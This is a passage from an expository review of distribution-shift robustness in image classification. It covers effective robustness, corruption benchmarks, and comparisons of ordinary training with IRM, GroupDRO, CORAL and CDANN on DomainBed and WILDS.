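| Starting network | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0.0 | n/a |
| With method A | 72.0% | 62.0% | 59.7% | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| With method B | 79.0% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| With method C | 77.0% | 68.0% | 65.3% | +2.7 | +3.8 |

Method A narrows the gap between the tests only by lowering accuracy on both. Method B makes the network more accurate in general, so it is worth using for accuracy on the new pictures, but it gives no special protection against the shift. Only method C both improves general accuracy and gives specific protection against the shift.

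In practice Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), fit a straight line to the logits and convert back. On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. Without the logits, the line would also give impossible accuracies for weak models, such as −9% for a model with 10% standard accuracy. They fit β only to models trained on ImageNet alone with no robustness method. The line's r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that it explains, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

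### Where the trend fails

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models follow a predictable trend. They do not follow a single line on ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones improved by at least 8 points for every point gained on ImageNet. The trend bends because of how the photographs were chosen, and Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend.

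A spurious correlation can disrupt the trend more seriously. Of the two invented cat-and-dog models described earlier, the one that relied on the background was more accurate on the standard test but less accurate on the balanced one, so ranking them by standard accuracy gives the wrong order. A line can't fit well when models differ widely in how much they rely on the background. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the same ImageNet pictures may rely on it to a similar degree, in which case a line can still fit their results well.

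*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. It tests ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data without using the labels, across 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. One method, Agreement, uses a pattern related to the accuracy trend: where standard and shifted accuracy lie on a line, the share of images on which two models give the same answer tends to lie on a similar line. Measuring agreement needs no labels. The table gives the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

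| Test set | What differs from the training data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 0.996 |
| ObjectNet | Room, rotation and viewpoint | 0.973 |
| NICO++ | Labelled contexts such as grass or water | 0.932 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land backgrounds | 0.473 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.422 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.162 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Only women who are ill | −0.530 |

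In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert largely to such spurious correlations. As a check, they ran the predictions separately for each class of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These subsets also contain one class each but have no strong spurious correlation. On them, Agreement's rank correlations stayed between 0.68 and 0.92.

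Some of the low figures may have other causes. The CelebA test has only 180 images, which makes any ranking of models noisy. The method also did badly on Terra Incognita, where the test set is not a single group picked for a spurious correlation. Background changes in themselves do not seem to be the problem, since the method worked well on NICO++.

### 204 models under 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested whether models that resist corruptions also resist natural shifts, after adjusting for standard accuracy. They collected 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them ordinary networks. Most of the others used a robustness method, such as data augmentation or a modified design, and 30 were trained on much more data. The 213 test conditions included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, video frames, the ImageNet-C corruptions at all severities, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an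 image computed to make a particular network fail.

Across models that were not trained in the standard way, the study measured the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between robustness to the artificial changes and effective robustness on new photographs.

| New pictures | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
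| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (YouTube frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

With a correlation of 0.24, differences in corruption robustness account for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They account for essentially none of the variation on ObjectNet, the only test set here that deliberately changes the background. The video frames are an exception, which Taori and colleagues leave for later work.

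Different versions of ResNet-50 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. DeepAugment, one of the methods in the table, makes training pictures by passing photographs through an image-processing network whose internal numbers have been randomly changed.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy under corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
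| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| Four of the test corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.1 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy under corruptions by almost 17 points, but raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by less than one point. Two ordinarily trained ResNet-50s in the collection had effective robustness of −0.8 and −0.4, so differences of this size mean little.

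Averaging over many corruptions could hide a few that predict well, so Taori and colleagues also examined each one separately. Brightness had the highest correlation on ImageNetV2, at 0.56, and reached 0.48 on ObjectNet. Those figures come from corrupted images saved as compressed files. When the researchers applied the brightness change in memory instead, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.11, so the result depends on how the images were stored, which has little to do with brightness.

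Even when a corruption score predicts robustness to natural shifts well, training a network to improve that score may not make it more robust to those shifts. A network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when tested on such pictures, while an ordinary network lost 12. On a test that takes the worst result among neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

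The worst-frame tests also show why relative robustness is needed. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But ResNet-50s trained this way were on average less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. As with method A above, the training had lowered accuracy on the standard frames even more.

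### The effect of more training data

More training data was the only change that gave effective robustness on several of the natural tests, and it did so unevenly.

| Network | Training data beyond standard ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 85.1% | +1.5 |
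| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million pictures collected by Google | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| BiT ResNet-101, three times as wide | ImageNet pictures from about 21,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.4 |

With its extra robustness, EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the study, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. The two networks trained on Google's pictures differ in design and training method, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the data.

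Taori and colleagues therefore varied the amount of data themselves, training networks on from a half to a thirty-second of the ImageNet pictures, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. Random subsets of ImageNet contain the same kinds of pictures as the whole, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding different kinds. The study also predates CLIP and the other models trained on captioned web pictures.

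Taori and colleagues saw a parallel with DomainBed, a comparison in which ordinary training did as well as eight methods designed for new domains.

### Evidence that corruptions do predict natural shifts

The same study found evidence in favour of augmentation on ImageNet-R, which some of the researchers behind AugMix released in 2020. This test set contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on these pictures and a ResNeXt-101 11.2 points. The correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, but only 0.35 across all the non-standard models.

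Other methods helped on ImageNet-R too. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on these pictures than its ordinary counterpart. Some models trained on extra data had even higher effective robustness, up to 29.1 points, but the web pictures they were trained on may have included paintings and drawings.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argued that the problem was the choice of corruptions. If a benchmark contains several kinds of noise and only one change of colour, noise dominates the average. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps by checking how far training on one helps with the other. Suppose training on blur raises a network's score on blurred pictures by 30 points, and training on noise raises it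 by 10. Noise training then gives a third of the benefit of blur training. If blur training gives half the benefit of noise training on noisy pictures, the overlap is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, or about 0.42.

Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions, lighting changes and spatial transformations. They then generated 1,000 benchmarks, each with three randomly chosen corruptions from every category. Across 21 models, they correlated the average loss of accuracy on each benchmark with the loss on natural test sets.

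| Natural test set | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Average correlation with balanced sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

Balance, more categories and more corruptions all helped. With six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.716 when each came from a different category and 0.668 when they came from only two. The balanced sets did better than ImageNet-C on hard pictures, renditions and drawings, but no better on ObjectNet and worse on ImageNetV2.

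There is further evidence that corruption scores can predict scores on real photographs from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, in two ways. They added the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes pictures at medium severity, and they used ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the correlation between the average scores on the two tests was 0.759.

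The correlations varied much more for individual conditions. Scores in synthetic and real snow had a correlation of 0.867, but the correlation was only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between synthetic brightness and real night scenes. Scores on synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it can predict.

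### Are the findings compatible?

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy and report a correlation of 0.807 between ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. Taori and colleagues adjusted for standard accuracy and report a correlation of −0.01 between ObjectNet and a similar set of corruptions. More accurate networks tend to lose less on both kinds of test, so raw losses can be correlated even if no model is more robust than its standard accuracy predicts. In Taori and colleagues' data, an ordinary ResNet-18 loses 34.8 points under corruptions and a ResNet-152 loses 30.5, and more accurate networks also tend to lose less on ImageNetV2.

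Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that raw losses are comparable only between models with similar standard accuracy, and say their models meet this condition. But their models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures, and networks of these types in Taori and colleagues' collection have standard accuracies of 62.4% and 84.2%. Standard accuracy may also explain why ImageNet-C scores predict accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

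An earlier study of video frames seems to have had the same problem. It found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on video, while Taori and colleagues found correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 after adjusting for standard accuracy. They note that the two studies also prepared their video frames differently.

The segmentation scores are unadjusted as well. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study from the same group, found that segmentation models that scored better on clean pictures also tended to score better under corruptions. This probably explains some of the 0.759 correlation. However, general quality does not easily explain why the correlation is much higher for snow than for fog, so the snow program may capture something specific about real snow.

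A raw correlation between corruption scores and accuracy on new photographs can still help someone choose among existing models, because it may identify the one that will be most accurate on such photographs. It cannot show that a training method adds robustness beyond general accuracy.

The kind of shift also matters, since a corruption might stand in for the imaging condition it imitates but not for a change of scene. The segmentation results partly fit this idea, because ACDC shows streets like those in Cityscapes in different weather and light. But the poor match for fog and night shows that a corruption can be a poor substitute even for the condition it imitates. The video results fit the idea better. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points, perhaps because online video is also heavily compressed.

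In the most direct comparison between natural test sets, DeepAugment with AugMix gave more than 10 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave none on ObjectNet. The paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R change an object's texture and colour while mostly keeping its shape, as do many of DeepAugment's distortions. Neither augmentation method moves objects to different settings, as ObjectNet does. This pattern would agree with Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most on corruptions that resemble it.

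ObjectNet is an imperfect test of this explanation because it changes the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint along with the background. A network could become less dependent on the background and still fail on an upside-down chair. Measuring the effect of the background alone requires pictures in which the background changes but the object's pose does not, or at least enough labelled pictures with each type of background for differences in pose to average out.

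## Robust training methods against ordinary training, 2019 to 2021

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores where each training image came from. Several other methods use that information to try to stop a network from relying on cues that hold only in some sources or settings. Four of the best known are invariant risk minimisation (IRM), group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), CORAL and class-conditional domain-adversarial training (CDANN). Two large comparisons, DomainBed (2020) and WILDS (2021), tested such methods on new domains and found little or no advantage over ERM.

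### Four objectives and one example

Suppose two image collections, A and B, each contain 500 dogs and 500 cats. In A, 90% of the dogs are outdoors and 90% of the cats are indoors. In B, both figures are 80%. The background therefore identifies the animal correctly in 85% of the pooled images. Shape does so in only 75%, because many of the animals are small or half hidden, but that figure is the same indoors and outdoors, and in both collections.

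The background rule gives its answer a probability of 85%, and the shape rule gives its answer 75%. The background rule's cross-entropy loss is 0.16 on each image it gets right and 1.90 on each one it gets wrong, which averages 0.42. The shape rule's loss averages 0.56, so ERM selects the background rule. A network could also combine the two cues, but the background is right about 65% of the time when they disagree, so the network's answers would still follow the background. In a new collection with half the images of each animal taken outdoors, the background rule would score 50% and the shape rule 75%.

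**GroupDRO** replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group. With L_g(f) as the average loss of model f on group g, it minimises

max over g of L_g(f)

GroupDRO keeps a weight q_g for each group, multiplies it at every step by exp(η L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to one, so groups with high losses count for more. If the groups are the four combinations of animal and setting, the background rule has a worst-group loss of 1.90, from dogs indoors and cats outdoors, and GroupDRO selects the shape rule, whose worst-group loss is 0.56. If the groups are just the two collections, it selects the background rule, whose higher loss, in B, is only 0.51. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst loss over sources amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses, and the background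 remains a useful predictor under every weighting of A and B. GroupDRO therefore needs labels for the right groups, and every group that matters must appear in the training set.

**IRM** looks for features from which the same final classifier is best in every source. Checking this exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. They multiply the network's output Φ by a number w and measure how steeply the loss in each source e changes at w = 1:

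Σ over e of [L_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of L_e(wΦ) at w = 1)²]

A slope of zero means that making the predictions more or less confident would not lower the loss in that collection. The background rule's 85% confidence is too low for A and too high for B, so its slopes are −0.087 and +0.087 and its penalty is 0.015 before multiplying by λ. The shape rule's 75% confidence is right in both collections, so its penalty is zero. Between these two rules, the shape rule has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 19, though ruling out mixtures of the two cues takes a larger λ. IRM assumes that the useful features predict the label equally well everywhere and that the misleading ones do not. If the background were right 85% of the time in both collections, the penalty would not discourage using it.

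**CORAL** makes the features themselves look alike across sources. With μ_i and C_i as the mean and covariance of the features in source i, its objective has the form

average loss + λ × Σ over pairs of sources of (‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖C_i − C_j‖²)

Half the images in both A and B are outdoors, so the background cue has the same mean and variance in each, and CORAL does not penalize a network that uses only the background. It would slightly penalize a network that used both background and shape, because the two cues are more strongly correlated in A, but the network could avoid this penalty by dropping shape. CORAL assumes that the useful features have the same distribution in every source. If A contained mostly dogs and B mostly cats, matching the features would remove the information that separates the classes.

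**CDANN** makes that comparison within each class. A second network, the discriminator, receives an image's features and class and predicts which source the image came from. With L_D as the discriminator's loss, the two networks have opposing objectives:

discriminator: minimise L_D; classifier: minimise average loss − λ L_D

Among the dogs, a discriminator that uses the background can be right 55% of the time by predicting A for outdoor images and B for indoor ones. With shape, it can do no better than 50%, so a large enough λ favours shape. CDANN assumes that the useful features look the same in every source within each class. That assumption would fail if A had mostly puppies and B mostly adult dogs.

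| Method | What it compares (lower is better) | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average loss | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| GroupDRO, animal-and-setting groups | Loss in the worst group | 1.90 | 0.56 |
| GroupDRO, collections as groups | Loss in the worse collection | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| IRM | Penalty before multiplying by λ | 0.015 | 0 |
| CORAL | Difference in mean and variance | 0 | 0 |
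| CDANN | Discriminator's accuracy within a class | 55% | 50% |

### GroupDRO when a network can memorise its training set

A large network can fit every training image, including the rare ones, which brings both the average and the worst-group training loss close to zero. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues show that GroupDRO can then lose its effect. They tested it on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on land. The remedy was stronger regularisation, meaning anything that stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

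| Training of the ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A regularised network cannot fit every group, so the training objective determines which groups it gets wrong. Under ERM, it lost accuracy on the rare ones. GroupDRO improved on ERM's best results, which came from standard settings, by 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. The 79-point gap on Waterbirds in the last row overstates the gain because ERM did worse there than under standard settings. GroupDRO's average accuracy stayed above 91% throughout. These gains are large, but the groups in these tests were known in advance and all appeared in training.

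### DomainBed

The task is harder in most research on domain generalisation, because the test domain is absent from training. By 2020 researchers had claimed that dozens of methods improved accuracy on new domains, but they had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) therefore introduced DomainBed, a program that runs every method under the same conditions. The paper's first version, from 2020, compared ERM with eight methods, and the 2021 version compared it with thirteen.

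| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | Handwritten digits with three different links between colour and label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | Digits at six angles |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four photograph collections |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
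| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four camera-trap locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Six styles, such as paintings and quick drawings |

Only Terra Incognita directly tests changed surroundings in photographs. Four of the others change the style or rotation of the picture, VLCS changes its source, and Colored MNIST changes a spurious correlation.

For each dataset, DomainBed holds out each domain in turn, trains on the rest, and tests on the one held out. Except on the digit datasets, every method starts from the same ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, and uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes. For every method and held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random sets of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). For example, IRM's λ ranges from 0.1 to 100,000. The whole study ran three times with new random choices and trained 58,000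 models in total.

Something must then choose among the 20 settings, and nobody in a real application has labelled images from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation keeps back a fifth of each training domain and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on those images. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each setting several times, omitting a different training domain each time, and picks the setting that does best on the omitted domains. It then retrains with that setting on all of them. This assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other.
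- Test-domain validation, or the oracle, picks the setting that does best on held-back images from the hidden domain. It uses information that a fair test would not allow, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it only for comparison.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| Method | What it adds to or changes in ERM | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
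| ERM | Nothing | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | Same best classifier in each domain | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| GroupDRO | More weight on domains with high loss | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| CORAL | Matches feature means and covariances | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| CDANN | Matches features within classes, with a discriminator | 65.6% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| DANN | Matches features overall, with a discriminator | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
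| MMD | Matches features by another distance | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| VREx | Penalises unequal losses across domains | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| Mixup | Blends images from different domains | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | Practises adapting between training domains | 66.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| MTL | Adds a summary of the domain as an input | 66.2% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| ARM | Computes that summary with a separate network | 66.1% | 62.2% | 68.1% |
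| SagNet | Randomises style and keeps content | 67.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| RSC | Drops the most active features during training | 66.1% | 62.7% | 68.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, although their table shows CORAL 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation. They report that no improvement was statistically significant and recommend either ERM or CORAL.

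IRM's average is 1.2 points below ERM's under training-domain validation, and about 1.0 of that comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. On Terra Incognita, IRM and CORAL both scored 47.6% and ERM 46.1%, a gap smaller than the 1.8-point standard error of ERM's score. GroupDRO scored 43.2% on the same dataset. DomainBed used whole domains as GroupDRO's groups, as did the version of GroupDRO in the example that failed to reject the background.

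Colored MNIST is like the example above, with colour in place of the background. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees with it 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third. When the third domain was held out for testing, ERM scored 10.0%, as a rule based on colour alone would, and IRM scored 10.2% with training-domain validation. Models that use colour do better on validation images from the training domains, so this selection method will reject a model that has learned shape even if one of the 20 settings produces it. IRM's advantage depended on having labelled images from the test domain. With the oracle, which uses them, IRM averaged 67.7% over the three domains and ERM 57.8%.

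### Why the earlier gains vanished

Much of the earlier progress seems to have come from changes that help ERM just as much. Replacing ResNet-18, which some older methods had used, with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on the five datasets of larger images by almost 4 points, and data augmentation added about half a point. The best published averages on PACS rose from about 69% to 88% over several years, but the usual network on that dataset also changed, from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then ResNet-50.

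With a ResNet-50 and proper tuning, ordinary training (ERM) averaged 81.9% on four common datasets. The best published results for each dataset, regardless of method, averaged 81.6%. On PACS, however, RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8%, against 85.5% for the new ERM baseline. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves under training-domain validation, it scored 85.2%.

Some earlier papers also did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters. If a researcher tunes a new method on the test domain but takes the baseline's score from an older paper, the new method gets an advantage unrelated to its objective. Using the test domain for selection (the oracle) instead of training-domain validation raised ERM's score by 2.1 points, more than the gap between most methods.

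Another reason equal tuning brings scores closer together is that many of the methods become nearly identical to ERM when the weight on their extra term is close to zero, and a random search can often find such a setting. A tie in DomainBed therefore shows that a method did not help under these selection rules, but not that its objective has no effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that no finite set of experiments can prove that a method never beats ERM.

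### WILDS

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in several fields to build WILDS from shifts that arise in practice, unlike the shift from photographs to cartoons, which few people need a classifier to handle. Six of the ten datasets in WILDS consist of images.

| Dataset | Images | Task | What defines a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 203,029 | Name the animal | One of 323 camera traps |
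| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | Find tumour tissue | One of 5 hospitals |
| FMoW | 523,846 | Name the land use in a satellite image | One of 16 years and 5 world regions |
| PovertyMap | 19,669 | Estimate wealth from a satellite image | One of 23 countries, urban or rural |
| RxRx1 | 125,510 | Identify the altered gene in a cell | One of 51 experimental batches |
| GlobalWheat | 6,515 | Locate heads of wheat | One of 47 places and times |

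Camelyon17 tests domain generalisation to a new hospital, and iWildCam tests it to new cameras. Either change alters many properties of the images at once. FMoW combines a shift in time with a shift across regions. Its test images come from later years than its training images, and its score is the accuracy in the worst region. In one example, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, the worst region.

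On all ten datasets, ERM did substantially worse on the shifted data than on data like its training set, and the existing robust methods did not close the gap. The consistent drop was partly a result of selection, because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that lowered performance. They left out several they had examined, including object recognition in driving scenes from different places, where the drop was small. The failure of the robust methods is more informative, because every dataset has several training domains with labels, which is the information that IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO are designed to use. Koh and colleagues also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

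### Later comparisons

ERM has continued to do well on DomainBed. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, cite a 2025 study in which ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ERM, outperformed all recent methods there. They also list WILDS among the benchmarks on which ERM has been hard to beat.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in a replication, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They compared ERM with eight specialised methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, tried the default hyperparameters and ten random settings for each method, and used training-domain validation. The table shows accuracy averaged over the hidden domains, with the last column for a model trained on the hidden domain itself.

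| Task and inputs | ERM | MOOSA | Best specialised method | Trained on hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens (video, sound, motion) | 63.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (same inputs) | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

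Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is accurate for the sentiment task but not for the motors, where the gain was 8.3 points. MOOSA, which trains a model to reconstruct one kind of input from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from them, beat ERM on average in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs that used several training domains. Other methods were less consistent. MBCD was the best method on the kitchen videos when it used pictures and motion, but it came last on the motors, below ERM. Much of the benefit may come from combining sound and pictures better, and that part would not carry over to classifiers of single photographs.

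### Explanations for ERM's strength

One explanation is that the methods do not achieve their objectives. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) separates a model's errors by cause and finds two common patterns. Many methods make the features alike across the training domains but not in the new domain, where the match matters. In other cases the features become more alike in all domains but less useful for telling the classes apart in the new one. Sagawa and colleagues' unregularised networks met the objective on the training images but still did badly on new images from the same groups. Zhu and colleagues also cite a theoretical paper from 2021 arguing that IRM and its alternatives do not fundamentally improve on ERM. But GroupDRO's gains on Waterbirds, and IRM's on Colored MNIST with the oracle, show that these objectives can work under favourable conditions.

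The benchmarks may not meet the conditions that the robust training methods rely on. Each method assumes that something stays the same across domains, and an assumption that suits one dataset may be wrong for another. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods which match overall feature distributions often align the background, gender or colour instead of the features that determine the label. Some of these methods did worse than ERM on datasets with spurious correlations, even though they had access to unlabelled test images. *OoD Bench* (2022) sorts benchmarks by which of two kinds of shift dominates and finds that methods which do well on one kind have limitations on the other. An average over seven dissimilar datasets would then favour a method that does not do badly on any of them, such as ERM.

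Zhu and colleagues compare a classifier that sees only the image with one that also receives information about the domain. The difference between their lowest possible error rates is at most the probability that the two best classifiers disagree. Suppose a tenth of the images in each of two equally large collections show both a dog and a cat, and collection A labels these images "dog" while collection B labels them "cat". A classifier that sees only the image must get half of them wrong, for an error of 5%, while one that knows the collection can get them all right. In most image benchmarks the correct label does not depend on the domain, so one classifier can be best everywhere and pooling the data loses nothing in principle. But ERM may still fail to find that classifier from a limited training set in which most cows stand on grass.

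### What pretraining supplies

Nearly all these comparisons start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's million or so labelled photographs, and it may have learned most of what it needs from them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested this by applying ERM to a pretrained ResNet-50 in two ways. One adjusts the whole network on the training domains, while the other adjusts only the last layer, so that nearly all the features come from pretraining. MoCo-v2, in the last row, is a way to pretrain on ImageNet's pictures without their labels.

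| Test images | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | With labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | With labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| VLCS, average | With labels | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | With labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average | MoCo-v2, without labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |

On Office-Home, training only the last layer, so that the model learned less from the training domains, beat ordinary ERM on new domains by 2.4 points. Most methods in DomainBed gained less than that over ERM. The advantage was largest where the test images resembled ImageNet, and it disappeared for sketches and with label-free pretraining. Yu and colleagues conclude that ordinary pretraining leaks information about the test domain, and they recommend that researchers compare methods using label-free pretraining or no pretraining. The ranking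 of ten methods changed under their revised rules.

"Leak" may be too strong a word, since someone building a real classifier would gladly use the pretrained features. Fine-tuning the whole network on a small dataset can also damage good features, which would explain some of the result even if the datasets did not especially resemble each other. Either way, if accuracy on the new domain depends mainly on pretraining, the choice between ERM and CORAL can change it only slightly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly suggested that a pretrained model's ImageNet accuracy largely determines its accuracy on new domains.

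### Whether the benchmarks can reveal a difference

A benchmark can show the benefit of removing a model's reliance on the background only if that reliance lowers accuracy on the benchmark. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks do not meet this kind of condition. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data, including the spurious ones, still does well on the shifted data.

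In the dogs and cats example, a benchmark can be misspecified even when the context really changes. Suppose that in a new collection the background indicates the correct animal in a share r of the images. The background rule then scores r, and the shape rule still scores 75%. If r falls from 85% to 78%, the background rule loses 7 points but still beats the shape rule, so a benchmark built on this collection would show a drop in accuracy and still rank ERM first. The ranking reverses only when r is below 75%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states a similar condition: the misleading correlation must reverse in the test data or become sufficiently weak.

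Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and prove that when these hold, shifted accuracy no longer rises linearly with standard accuracy. The linear trend on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet can therefore be a warning sign that these benchmarks may not expose such reliance. The team examined widely used datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found the trend in most of them. For better tests, they suggest looking for outside events that changed the data, such as a pandemic.

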